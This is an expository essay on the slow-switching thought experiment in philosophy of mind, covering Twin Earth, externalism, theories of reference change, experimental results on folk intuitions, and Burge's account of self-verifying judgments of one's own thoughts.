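# Slow Switching: How Concepts Can Change Their Referents Unnoticed, and What This Means for Self-Knowledge

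## Twin Earth and the traveler moved without knowing it

Slow switching is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A person is moved, without knowing it, to a place that looks just like home but where a familiar word, such as "water", applies to a different substance. Many philosophers hold that after years there, the person's thoughts come to be about the local substance, although nothing in the person's experience marks the change. Tyler Burge described the case in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). Paul Boghossian used it in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) to argue that if Burge is right about what thoughts are, people cannot know their own minds. The case also raises questions about memory, reasoning and whether someone can go on pursuing the same goal.

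All of this depends on a view about what makes a thought the thought it is. The best-known argument for that view is an older thought experiment called Twin Earth.

### Putnam's two liquids

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, asked his readers to imagine a planet called Twin Earth. It matches Earth so closely that some of its people speak English. But the liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H2O. It has a long, complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and nobody could tell it from water at ordinary temperatures and pressures. The people of Twin Earth call this liquid "water", though philosophers call it twater.

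Visitors from Earth with the right instruments would soon discover the difference, so Putnam sets the story in about 1750, before either planet has the chemistry to detect it. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and inner monologue, and they would use the same words to express their beliefs about what each calls "water." Yet Oscar's word refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. Their scientists would have needed about fifty more years to discover that the two men understood the word differently.

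Putnam argues that "water" already referred to H2O in 1750, when nobody had heard of H2O. He starts from the way people explain such words. A speaker points at a glass and says "this is water". Something then counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that the glass holds what the speaker's community usually calls "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid is a question for science, and people can get it wrong for centuries. An English speaker of 1750 who came across XYZ might have mistakenly called it "water". Speakers a hundred years later could avoid the mistake without having changed what the word means. On this account, a word's referent, the thing or kind it picks out, depends partly on samples in the speaker's surroundings, which is why Putnam says that meanings "just ain't in the head".

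Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar cannot have an exact double on a planet without any. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, points out that this problem is specific to the example and that one can choose another, such as aluminum, which people do not normally swallow. A more serious objection is that XYZ is just another kind of water. Burge answers that anyone who says so must say the same about look-alikes of aluminum and helium, which he finds completely implausible. He assumes the point without proof because he considers it more obvious than any argument for it, so Twin Earth will do little to persuade a reader who disagrees.

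### From referents to contents

Putnam drew his conclusion about words and allowed that the two Oscars might have the same thoughts. Burge argued that their thoughts differ too. When a man on Earth hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, his double, thinking the same words, hopes that there is some twater within twenty miles. A lake of XYZ would fulfil only the double's hope. The two hopes differ in content, which is what a hope is about, rather than in how they feel or which words express them.

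Inferring different contents from different referents requires an extra premise, that a term's meaning determines what it refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) traces this premise to the logician Gottlob Frege. It implies that two concepts with the same content cannot have different referents. Oscar's concept and his double's have different referents, so they differ in content. Since the two men are alike on the inside, what is inside a person does not by itself determine what the person thinks.

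One can try to reject the extra premise. Burge himself describes a case where it would be wrong to infer a difference in content. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If we replaced the apple with one that looks the same but is rotten inside, his belief would be false, but we need not say that he believes anything new, because he applies the same content to a different apple. Perhaps "water" similarly means something like "the liquid around here". The two Oscars would then share a content and apply it to different lakes.

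Putnam had encouraged this reading by comparing "water" to words like "here" and "now", whose referents vary with the occasion. Burge objects that "water", as English speakers use it, does not vary like that. An astronaut from Earth who has just landed on Twin Earth and says "it is cold here" is talking about Twin Earth. But if the same astronaut points to a stream of XYZ and says "there is water in that stream", the statement is false, because "water" still has its old referent, at least for the moment. Putnam later accepted Burge's interpretation.

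### A difference in usage alone

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) had already described a case in which the surroundings have the same chemistry and the only relevant difference is how other people use a word. A patient has many ordinary, correct beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, accepts the correction, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

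Burge then imagines the same man living the same life in a different community, up to the moment when he reports his fear. His body has the same history, he feels the same pains, and he hears and speaks the same words at the same times. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh.

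Burge holds that in the second case the man has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, no other word he knows does either, and it is hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. His beliefs are about a broader class of ailments, which Boghossian later called "tharthritis". Saying "I have arthritis in my thigh" is a mistake in the first community but fits local usage in the second. Burge notes that the man could have died the moment he first told the doctor of his fear, so nothing that happens afterwards explains the difference between the two cases.

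The example widens the range of concepts the argument covers. Few people know the chemistry of everything they can name, and nearly everyone also uses words that they only partly understand and would let a doctor or a dictionary correct. For these words, the argument requires only a neighboring community that uses them slightly differently, rather than another planet.

### Externalism, wide content and narrow content

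Externalism, which Burge calls anti-individualism, is the view that the content of many thoughts depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. Burge writes in a 1988 article that sorting many of a person's thoughts into kinds "is necessarily dependent on relations that the person bears to" those surroundings (quoted in Kraay 2002, *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*). The view has support besides Twin Earth. Several theories of meaning hold that a concept gets its content from its causal connections with things in the world, and these theories lead more or less directly to externalism.

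Some philosophers, including Farkas in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, reject externalism. Others accept it for "wide" content but add a "narrow" kind that depends only on what is inside the thinker. On one account, narrow content is a function that takes an environment as input and returns the wide content that the concept has there. It returns water for Earth and twater for Twin Earth. Oscar and his double share the function, so their narrow contents are the same. Narrow content may well escape the difficulty about self-knowledge, but the dispute concerns wide content, which determines whether Oscar's thought is true of the liquid in front of him.

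### The traveler

Twin Earth compares two men, each of whom spends his whole life with only one of the two concepts. In Burge's 1988 case, a single person acquires both by moving back and forth several times between Earth and Twin Earth, staying long enough each time to acquire the local concepts. The traveler is definitely thinking about water on some occasions and definitely about twater on others. He doesn't know that he has moved, because he goes to sleep at home and wakes in a matching bed in a matching house. The course notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote Burge as saying that the person would have "no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

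After decades of this, someone tells the traveler about the moves and asks which periods he spent on which planet. He cannot answer, because however many old thoughts he recalls and compares, he finds nothing to sort them by planet. Not having known about the moves therefore doesn't fully explain his inability, since learning about them doesn't help him identify the periods.

Boghossian tells the same story about a traveler who may never have heard of Twin Earth, or of the idea that thoughts depend on surroundings. Suppose this traveler has been back on Earth long enough to think about arthritis again, and someone asks whether he has recently had thoughts about a similar ailment that was not quite arthritis. He would presumably say no. If externalism is true, he would be wrong about his own recent thoughts.

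In a version with a single move, Oscar grows up on Earth and learns no chemistry. When he is thirty, a secret government operative (a detail from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) takes him to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he never returns. On some day before the move (t1), and again on some day many years after it (t2), Oscar thinks, "Water is wet." At t1 he is thinking about water. On his first morning on Twin Earth his word still refers to H2O, so he is mistaken when he calls the liquid in his glass "water". But he goes on drinking XYZ and discussing it with people who have never known anything else, and by t2, externalists say, his word refers to XYZ and his thought is about twater. This change is called a slow switch. To Oscar, the thought at t2 seems just like the thought at t1.

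### The apparent conflict

People ordinarily know what they are thinking without checking anything. Boghossian's example is the thought that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. Anyone who thinks this knows at once that they are thinking it, before the thought has affected their behavior in a way that would let an observer identify it. Armchair self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own thoughts that does not require investigating one's surroundings. Boghossian grants that people have thoughts they are unaware of and that they deceive themselves, so the claim is only that people often know their thoughts directly.

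Externalism seems to threaten even this modest claim. It seems that Oscar can know he is thinking about water only if he knows he is not thinking about twater. Which one he is thinking about depends on which liquid has surrounded him, and he cannot find that out by introspection. So he would have to investigate the liquid before he could know his own thought.

Boghossian states this argument and calls it too quick. A person can know by looking that there is a dime in her hand without being able to rule out every imaginable counterfeit. Someone who has never left Earth can perhaps ignore twater in the same way. The traveler is in a different position because he has actually had the twin thought, or will have it. The argument therefore depends on moving one man between the planets, and two men who each stay on their own planet would not be enough.

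Incompatibilists think externalism conflicts with armchair self-knowledge, and compatibilists think it doesn't. Burge is a compatibilist, and he told the traveler's story to answer the objection it raises. Incompatibilists also have a separate argument that doesn't involve the traveler. If Oscar could know from the armchair both that he is thinking about water and that such a thought requires certain surroundings, he could deduce facts about the outside world without looking at it.

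Most of those who discuss the conflict would count it against externalism, and also against the theories of meaning that lead to externalism. A minority would rather give up armchair self-knowledge, because they think the case for externalism is stronger than anything philosophers have established about introspection. Boghossian thinks that nobody can seriously give up such self-knowledge. Acting on an intention, for example, presupposes that one knows what one intends. Justification also depends on self-knowledge if it requires a person to see how one belief supports another, because the person must then already know what the beliefs are. If that knowledge always had to come from further evidence, the demand for evidence would never end.

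Boghossian does not think that retreating to narrow content would help either. On the leading accounts, the internal facts that determine a thought's narrow content are facts about its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Nobody can discover these facts just by inspecting the thought. Boghossian compares an imaginary currency in which all coins look exactly alike and a coin's value depends on which mint struck it, so nobody could tell what a coin is worth by looking at it. He therefore calls the problem a paradox, in which acceptable premises lead to a conclusion that nobody can accept. He hopes that stating it clearly will show under what conditions self-knowledge is possible, but admits that he cannot yet see what those conditions are.

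## How the traveler's concepts change after the move

Most externalists agree that Oscar is wrong to call XYZ "water" on his first morning on Twin Earth and right to do so many years later. They disagree about how his concept changes in between and about whether he still has the old one at the end.

Oscar's mistake on the first morning rules out a very simple kind of externalism, in which people think about whatever liquid surrounds them at the time. If that were right, his concept would change during the flight, and an operative who moved him back and forth every hour would change it every hour. Externalists appeal to his history instead. Oscar's word refers to H2O because he spent thirty years drinking H2O, washing in it and talking about it with people who did the same. One morning on Twin Earth adds very little to that history. A theory of slow switching has to explain which parts of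 the history matter and how new experience comes to outweigh the old.

### Remembered samples

Putnam's account of "water" appeals to samples, which suggests one way the traveler's concept could change. Oscar doesn't carry samples with him, so something must keep them connected to his word. Jane Heal (1998) thinks memory does this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, she holds that people can use words for natural kinds, such as water or gold, only because they remember particular specimens and can usually recognize them again. These specimens set the standard for the word, which also applies to other things that resemble them. On this view, a slow switch happens when specimens from the new place become the standard.

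On the first morning, all the specimens that Oscar remembers are on Earth, so the XYZ in his glass doesn't meet the standard. Within days, if someone asks him what he means by "water", he might mention what he bathed in last week, what he skated on last winter, what is in his glass and what comes out of the tap. Some of these are H2O and some are XYZ, so Heal asks under what conditions a switch is complete.

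Heal herself thinks it probably never will be, because as long as Oscar remembers the pond he skated on as a boy, that pond can go on setting the standard alongside the local tap. She concludes that an unwitting traveler confuses two natural kinds, and that describing his thoughts as having switched from one kind to the other is a mistake.

### How "Madagascar" moved

Another explanation comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, which holds that a name refers to whatever its first users attached it to. Later speakers learn the name from others, intend to use it as those others did, and so keep its referent. Kripke extended this picture to words like "water". Koch and Wiegmann (2021), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, point out that if a group of people moved to Twin Earth, their word "water" should go on referring to H2O indefinitely,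 because it was properly introduced and none of them intends to change its referent. Kripke acknowledged that names can change their referents, but he said that explaining this would take more theory than he had developed.

Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that names change their referents even when nobody means them to. His example was "Madagascar", which once applied to part of the African mainland and now applies to an island. Historical notes on the website of Japan's National Institute of Informatics trace the island's name to a copying error involving a name for Mogadishu in manuscripts of Marco Polo's book. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) puts the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. Evans also imagined that someone accidentally swaps two babies, Jack and John. Everyone keeps calling the child in Jack's crib "Jack", and in time that seems to be his name.

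Evans thought that Kripke had picked the wrong causal connection, and that a name's reference depends less on the original naming than on where speakers' present information comes from. The information people have today about "Madagascar" comes mostly from the island, so they are talking about the island. Koch and Wiegmann apply the idea to "water". When travelers from Earth arrive on Twin Earth, everything they believe about "water" comes from H2O. Over the years, more and more of it comes from XYZ. Their word begins to cover XYZ as well, and may eventually stop covering H2O.

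In later work, Evans divided such a change into three phases. In the first, someone has swapped one thing for another without anybody noticing, and the name still refers to the original. In the second, speakers have information from both things, and Evans says the name has no referent. The name refers to the replacement only in the third phase, when the information from the original has gone. Evans thought this phase was possible in theory but hard to reach, because old information survives even when a new generation replaces the people who knew the original. It would be even harder for Oscar to reach, since he himself remembers thirty years on Earth. On this account, he might spend the rest of his life in the second phase.

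In a related account, *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt (2025) calls the perceptual contact that ties a name to a thing a "grounding". A child's naming ceremony is a grounding, and so is each later occasion when someone sees the child and uses the name. A name normally has many groundings, and its referent changes when the pattern of groundings changes.

Devitt also explains why a single mistake has so little effect. In an example of Kripke's, someone sees Smith raking leaves, takes him for Jones, and makes a remark about "Jones". The speaker has Smith in mind, but the name still refers to Jones. Similarly, on his first morning, Oscar has in mind the XYZ in front of him, but his word "water" still refers to H2O. Unlike Kripke's speaker, though, Oscar goes on making the same mistake every day for years.

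Koch and Wiegmann mention a further problem with extending this from names to words for stuff. Any sample belongs to many kinds. The XYZ in Oscar's glass is also a drink and a clear liquid. A theory on which contact anchors the word must therefore explain why it anchors the word to XYZ in particular. If it anchored the word to clear, drinkable liquids in general, moving to Twin Earth would not change what the word refers to.

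Some philosophers still defend the original theory. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson answers the Madagascar example by treating each utterance of a name as an event, because events sometimes have features that become clear only later. If this is also true of "water", perhaps nobody could tell during Oscar's first years on Twin Earth what his word referred to at the time.

### New people to talk to

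After the move, Oscar also talks with different people. Burge's arthritis example suggests that other people's usage can affect what someone thinks even when the physical surroundings are the same. Accordingly, Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, says the traveler gains a new concept through contact with XYZ and with people who call it "water".

It is less clear why this second influence should take years. Oscar was always willing to let the people around him correct his use of words, and he believes they are still the same people. If this willingness were enough, he would acquire the local concepts as soon as he got up. Anyone who thinks both that the community matters and that Oscar is wrong on the first morning needs to explain the delay.

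On Devitt's account of how people pick up names from one another, speakers don't have to defer to the people they learned a name from, or even remember who they were. It is enough that their ability to use the name goes back through those people to the ones who introduced it. Oscar's ability to use "water" goes back to speakers on Earth. Each conversation on Twin Earth connects it a little more closely to local speakers, but the old connections remain, so the new community's influence builds up gradually, as contact with the liquid does.

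### When the change happens

A toy calculation shows how much the timing depends on details these theories leave open. No author holds the theory it uses. Suppose that Oscar's word "water" refers to whichever liquid has the greater total weight among all his past encounters with what he calls "water", and that these encounters happen at a steady rate.

If every encounter counts equally, then after n years on Twin Earth the share of Oscar's encounters that involved XYZ is n/(30 + n). This share reaches one half after thirty years, when Oscar is sixty. Words he learned late would change sooner. If he first came across aluminum at twenty-five, he would have only five years of encounters with it before the move, and "aluminum" would change its referent when he was thirty-five.

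If an encounter loses half its weight every year, and the most recent year has a weight of 1, then the year before it has a weight of 1/2, the year before that 1/4, and so on. The earlier years always total less than 1, however many there are. One year on Twin Earth therefore outweighs Oscar's whole life on Earth.

The timing also depends on how large a majority we require. If the word changes only when XYZ makes up nine tenths of the total, Oscar must wait 270 years when all encounters count equally, but only about three years and four months when each encounter's weight halves every year. Evans would reject this exercise, since he said that the dominant source of someone's information is not simply the one that supplied the most. But he did not work out in detail what else counts.

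We can't say when the traveler's concepts change without first choosing a theory of reference. On Kripke's picture they never change, and Heal thinks the change is probably never complete. Burge avoids the problem by stipulating that the traveler stays long enough to acquire the local concepts, so he only needs to assume that some length of stay would be enough.

Color cases show the same dependence on theory. In 1990 the philosopher Ned Block described Inverted Earth, where everything has the complement of its color on Earth, so ripe tomatoes are green. The inhabitants' color words are inverted too, so they call green tomatoes "red". Someone moves a traveler there and, without her knowledge, puts color-inverting lenses in her eyes. The two inversions cancel out, so tomatoes still look red to her. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* (Bain, 2007) asks whether, fifty years later, her experience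 of a tomato still represents it as red.

Whether the traveler's experience still represents red after fifty years depends on what makes an experience represent a particular color. One theory is that an experience represents the color that causes it in conditions typical for the person having it. Wearing the lenses is now typical for the traveler, so her experience has come to represent green. Another theory is that an experience represents the color that causes it in the conditions for which human eyes evolved. Those conditions haven't changed, so her experience still represents red, however long she stays.

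Block thinks that what the traveler's experience represents changes. But since she notices no difference, he thinks what it is like for her to see a tomato stays the same. Bain argues that if her experience comes to represent green, then what it is like must also change, even though she doesn't notice. He also thinks externalists can defend either answer about whether the change happens, and that they should choose their theory of representation first and use it to settle the question.

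### What ordinary speakers say

These theories rest partly on philosophers' judgments about when Oscar's statements are true. Koch and Wiegmann tested whether other people share these judgments in two preregistered online experiments, each with 200 native English speakers. Participants first practiced distinguishing what is true from what a speaker has good reason to believe. About a quarter failed this stage and did not continue.

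In the first experiment, participants read about people from Earth who arrive on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. In one version of the story, the group settles there and spends forty years drinking the liquid, bathing in it and calling it "water". In the other, a side effect of teleportation makes everyone sleep for forty years. In both versions, Mary then repeats her remark at the same pond. Participants judged whether the remark was true each time. The second experiment had the same design but used salt and a white crystal from a cave.

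| Version of the story | Called the remark true on arrival | Called it true forty years later | Changed from false to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water", forty years of use | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| "Water", forty years asleep | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| "Salt", forty years of use | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| "Salt", forty years asleep | 12% | 16% | 9% |

Most participants agreed with externalists about the first day. The sleepers spent as long on Twin Earth as the settlers, so the difference between them suggests that a word's referent changes through use, not just the passage of time. Since the settlers remained a community of their own, participants who saw a change were not simply deferring to how people already there used the word.

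But many participants saw no change. Among those who thought the settlers' remark false on arrival, 68 percent in the water experiment and 53 percent in the salt experiment still thought it false forty years later. Koch and Wiegmann suspected that some of them thought forty years was too short, so they ran a follow-up with the salt story. This time 45 percent saw a change. They asked the participants who still called the remark false whether it would always be false, and 28 percent of these said it would eventually become true. Koch and Wiegmann add these to the 45 percent who saw a change, and count 61 percent against Kripke's picture and 39 percent for it. They describe this as new but not decisive evidence for the theories of Evans and Devitt.

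Some of the answers are hard to interpret. Between 26 and 39 percent of participants called the remark made on arrival false but also said that the word referred to XYZ, or to both substances, which would make the remark true. Koch and Wiegmann suspect that these participants were reporting what the speaker had in mind. The answers about truth also don't show what happened to the old concept, because Mary's later remark is true whether "water" now refers only to XYZ or to both liquids.

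### What Oscar is left with

On the replacement view, a slow switch replaces Oscar's water concept with the twater concept. On the addition view, he gains the twater concept and keeps the water concept, although he can't tell them apart. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian notes that people usually describe slow switching as replacement. He does the same for simplicity, but he finds the addition view coherent and "a lot more interesting".

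Burge always assumed the second way, cohabitation. In a 1998 footnote that Kraay quotes, he writes that "displacement was never part of the switching cases" as he understood them. He says he hadn't argued against displacement in 1988 largely because he thought it clearly implausible.

One reason to prefer addition, according to Gibbons, is that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take away an old one. Suppose Oscar, after many years on Twin Earth, talks about the first time he swam in the ocean as a child and says the water was really salty. Gibbons finds it fairly clear that Oscar is thinking about the H2O he swam in.

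Peter Ludlow defends the replacement view. He thinks that the earlier contents must fade because someone who has settled on Twin Earth lives in a new network of causal and social relations. Kraay replies that both sides are making empirical claims without evidence, and that externalism by itself supports neither. He prefers the addition view because it lets travelers remember their earlier thoughts.

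The dispute depends partly on whether a person's causal history determines what a word refers to in general or what each thought is about. If all of Oscar's "water" thoughts are about whichever liquid supplied most of his information, then once XYZ becomes the main source, even his "water" thoughts about childhood are about XYZ, and the new concept has replaced the old one. If each thought is about whatever caused it, the old concept survives in thoughts caused by old experiences. Most of the evidence for slow switching comes from remarks about liquid in front of the speaker, where the two approaches give the same result.

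Oscar might instead have a single concept that covers both liquids, either permanently or until he acquires one that covers only XYZ. Or there might be no fact about which liquid his word refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that he might express more than one concept each time he says "water".

To see how these outcomes differ, suppose a visitor from Earth hands Oscar, now an old man, a bottle of H2O, and he says "this is water". If the twater concept has replaced the old one, he is wrong, although he would have been right as a boy. If he has one concept that covers both liquids, he is right, and he would also be right about a bottle of XYZ. If there is no fact about what his word refers to, there may be no fact about whether he is right. If he has both concepts, whether he is right depends on which one he is using.

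### What makes a thought a water thought

Boghossian raises this last problem in a note and finds no simple answer to it. If both concepts are available to a traveler who thinks "I have arthritis", what makes it true that the thought involves one concept and not the other? This is a separate question from how the traveler could know which concept the thought involves.

The traveler's location at the time can't alone determine which of the two concepts he is using, because then a quick switch would be enough to change what he thinks. Nothing inside him seems to determine it either. Thoughts involving either concept lead to the same further thoughts and actions, he puts them into the same words, and any accompanying feelings are the same.

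Gibbons answers by appealing to the causes of each thought, and supports this with an everyday example. You have two cousins called Vinnie, one on your mother's side and one on your father's. Because they look alike and you have never seen them together, you think they are one person. At dinner, your mother's relatives talk about Aunt Clara's wedding. You remember seeing Vinnie dance there and say, "Vinnie sure can dance." A week later, your father's relatives are discussing a party at Uncle Tony's. You remember seeing Vinnie dance there too, and you say the same thing.

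Gibbons thinks you are clearly talking about a different cousin each time, even though you can't tell your two beliefs apart and would act on them in the same way. Each remark comes from a memory of one particular man, in a conversation about that man. If this is right, two thoughts that seem identical to the thinker can be about different things. When Oscar asks a waiter for "water", he is asking for XYZ, and when he talks about swimming as a child, he is talking about H2O.

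Gibbons admits that many thoughts about the cousins are not definitely about either. You might believe that Vinnie is a lawyer because of one thing you heard about the first cousin and another you heard about the second. This limits his answer in Oscar's case. After years on Twin Earth, Oscar's belief that water is wet rests on experience of both liquids. Its causes trace back to both H2O and XYZ, so the method that works for particular memories may not determine which liquid a general belief like this one is about.

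### Water and gin

Heal presents the difficulty with a single sentence. "Water is the only thing I now drink," Oscar says long after the move, "however, many years ago, I drank water fortified by gin." He drank the water and gin on Earth.

If Oscar uses "water" in the same sense both times, both uses are about the same liquid. One can argue that this liquid is twater (XYZ), because his first "water" is about the liquid he drinks now. But one can equally well argue that it is H2O, because his second "water" expresses a memory of something he drank on Earth.

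Both arguments rest on the premise that the word keeps its sense, and each fixes the meaning of one occurrence and interprets the other to match. Heal sees no obvious reason to prefer the first argument, and thinks the second may give the better interpretation for some purposes. Gibbons could reject the shared premise and say that Oscar means XYZ the first time and H2O the second. But then the word changes its content mid-sentence, even though Oscar believes he is contrasting two ways of drinking the same thing.

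According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no externalist has discussed at length how to choose between such interpretations. Besides Heal, it names Sanford Goldberg, whose *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases* (2005) offers some tentative rules. Goldberg suggests that we should normally interpret what Oscar says in relation to the place where he now lives. He makes exceptions when Oscar has only just arrived, when Oscar's reasons for a belief make sense only if the belief concerns his earlier surroundings, and when Oscar means to report a particular event from memory and that event took place on Earth.

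The third exception fits the remark about gin. By his second "water", Oscar may mean the stuff he used to mix with gin, which was H2O. But this intention may not outweigh the normal rule, since he also thinks he is using the word as his neighbors do. Goldberg proposes a further test for the second and third exceptions. If Oscar would deny that he was talking about the Twin Earth liquid once someone told him about the move, we should interpret his remark in relation to Earth. Oscar would presumably say that he meant whatever was in his glass at the time. The test makes the content of his remark depend partly on how he would react to learning about the move, even if he never learns about it.

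## Knowing what one is thinking while thinking it

Long after the move, at t2, Oscar thinks that water is wet, and by then his thought is about twater. Suppose he reflects on his thought and judges, "I am thinking that water is wet." According to incompatibilists, he can't know this until he finds out which liquid surrounds him. Burge replied in 1988 that Oscar doesn't need to find this out, because a judgment like this one is always right about what the person making it is thinking.

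### A judgment that contains the thought it reports

Burge took his model from Descartes, who found that he could not doubt that he was thinking, since doubting is a way of thinking. The course notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* quote Burge extending this model from "I am now thinking" to fuller judgments, such as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration." Nobody can make this judgment without at the same time thinking that writing requires concentration. The judgment attributes only that thought to the thinker, so making the judgment is enough for it to be true. Burge calls such judgments self-verifying and the knowledge they express basic self-knowledge.

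"Thinking" has a weak sense here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, to think that something is so is just to have some mental state with that content. Someone who judges "I am thinking that cats are reptiles" is right even if she doesn't believe that cats are reptiles. She may have other thoughts at the same time, some of them unconscious. She may even wonder whether her judgment is true, although it cannot be wrong.

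Nobody can write down "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing down "water is wet". Similarly, nobody can judge that they are thinking that water is wet without thinking that water is wet. The philosopher T. Parent, who makes this comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, thinks that Burge misidentified the source of this guarantee. Burge stresses the phrase "with this very thought", by which the judgment refers to itself. Parent objects that this connects the judgment only to itself, while Burge needs to connect it to the thought about water. Parent would drop the phrase and rely on the fact that the thought about water is part of the judgment.

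Donald Davidson and John Heil defended views similar to Burge's at about the same time. They seem to describe the connection between a thought and the judgment about it in more causal terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*. Causes sometimes fail to have their usual effects, so a causal connection might not rule out every error. Burge can claim that these judgments are infallible because he takes the thought to be part of the judgment, and a whole can never occur without its parts.

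To deal with slow switching, Burge also needs "water" to have the same content in the report as in the thought. In *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays, Begby explains that the person making the report reuses the concept from the original thought, so whatever in the surroundings gave the concept its content in the thought gives it the same content in the report. Burge describes the two contents as "logically locked" together.

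At t1, before the move, Oscar thinks that water is wet and correctly judges that he is thinking that water is wet. At t2 he thinks that twater is wet. The words "I am thinking that water is wet" now express his judgment that he is thinking that twater is wet, so he is right again. *Content and Self-Knowledge* quotes Burge's verdict on a traveler like Oscar: "In both cases the person is right and as fully justified as ever."

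At t2, Oscar is right to call his thought a thought about "water", because his word by then refers to XYZ (twater), which is what he is thinking about. Anyone who thinks he is wrong is confusing his word with ours. When people on Earth repeat his sentence, their word refers to H2O, so the sentence would be false of him.

The guarantee covers what he is thinking, but not whether the thought is true. On his first morning on Twin Earth, he is wrong when he says "this is water" of the XYZ in his glass. But if he then judges "I am thinking that this is water", he is right, because that false thought is the one he is having.

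### Burge's comparison with seeing

Burge also attacks the assumption that people can know what they are thinking only if they first know about the conditions that give the thought its content. This assumption makes externalism look like a threat to self-knowledge, but nobody accepts its equivalent for perception. You can see an apple on a table only if the light is good enough and nobody has arranged mirrors to deceive you, but you can know the apple is there without first establishing these things. If you had to establish them first, you would have to look around to check the light, and you would then have to check the conditions for that look too.

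Boghossian agrees that people can know a fact without knowing what it depends on. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, he says that a coin's roundness depends on how the molecules at its edge are arranged, yet people can tell that a coin is round without knowing anything about molecules. But roundness is a property of the coin itself, and he thinks a thought's content is more like the value of the identical coins in his imaginary currency, which no one could learn by inspecting a coin.

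The comparison with perception removes a bad argument against Burge but doesn't yet explain how Oscar knows what he is thinking. Burge's explanation begins with a difference between self-knowledge and perception, which is that Oscar doesn't inspect his thought. The apple would be on the table whether or not anyone judged that it was, so a judgment about it can be wrong through bad luck. In Begby's example, someone places a mirror so that an apple behind you seems to be in front of you. You are mistaken even though your eyes and mind are working perfectly, which Burge calls a brute error. Oscar's judgment about what he is thinking can't go wrong in this way, because the thought is part of the judgment. Anyone can also see the apple, whereas only Oscar can know his thought by thinking it.

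Boghossian concludes that, on Burge's view, people's knowledge of their thoughts is based on nothing, or at least nothing empirical. He finds this hard to believe. If such knowledge took no work, it shouldn't matter how much attention people paid to their thoughts, but it does seem to matter. Adults are better than children at reporting what goes on in their minds, and some adults are better than others. People also overlook some of their mental states and misjudge others. He thinks we can explain these failures only if knowing one's own mind is an achievement that depends on getting the right evidence.

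Kraay points out that these facts would count against Burge only if Burge had claimed that all self-knowledge is infallible, and Boghossian himself later shows how few judgments Burge's guarantee covers. A child who is very bad at telling whether she is angry or just tired still can't judge that she is thinking that it is raining without thinking that it is raining.

### Beliefs, fears and thoughts just past

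Boghossian tests the guarantee by changing Burge's example. Suppose someone judges "I believe that writing requires concentration." Making this judgment involves thinking that writing requires concentration, but not believing it, so the judgment could be false. The same is true of "I desire that writing require concentration." People have standing states, such as beliefs and long-term desires, even when they are thinking about something else, and they can be wrong about them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, a therapist tells Kate that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, but she actually trusts her mother.

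The guarantee doesn't cover people's feelings, even ones they are having right now. A person can judge "I fear that writing requires concentration" without having that fear. As *Content and Self-Knowledge* explains in a note, nobody can bring about a sudden fright just by judging that they have one, so the fright can't be part of the judgment in the way a thought can.

Boghossian's last example is the judgment "I just now thought that writing requires concentration." However short the interval, the earlier thought is not part of this judgment, which is true only if that thought occurred. Boghossian considers knowing a thought just after having it to be the central kind of self-knowledge. He grants that a person could not have been wrong about the thought if it had been part of a judgment about itself. But it wasn't, so this guarantee doesn't explain how the person knows about it. Burge conceded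 in 1996 that the special features of his examples depend on the present tense.

Even some present-tense judgments about what one is asserting can be false. Kraay cites Rockney Jacobsen's example "I assert what Kant asserted", which is false if the speaker has misunderstood Kant. This judgment describes a content but does not contain it. Burge's guarantee applies only when the person thinks the content itself in making the judgment.

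A defender of Burge can answer part of this by separating a state's content from the attitude someone takes to it, such as belief, fear or doubt. Suppose that at t2 Oscar judges "I fear that the water in this well is bad." If he has only a mild suspicion, he may be wrong to call it fear. But the slow switch raised a doubt about whether he could know which liquid his state was about, and he seems to have got that right. Gibbons, quoted by Kraay, says that Burge's account explains how we know what we believe, but not how we know that we believe it. Some philosophers think externalism threatens knowledge of attitudes too, since what counts as "belief" might vary between linguistic communities.

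This answer assumes that Oscar reports his state with the same concept that the state involves, and on the addition view he might not. Suppose he formed a belief as a boy that the water in a certain pond was deep. That belief is about H2O, and he still has it. If he reports it at t2 with his twater concept, he attributes to himself a belief he doesn't have. Burge's guarantee can't prevent this mistake, because the old belief isn't part of the judgment about it. Oscar could also make this mistake about a thought that ended a moment ago, but it would be rarer. His concepts take years to change, so he would have to think with one concept and then happen to report the thought with the other.

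### How much Burge's account explains

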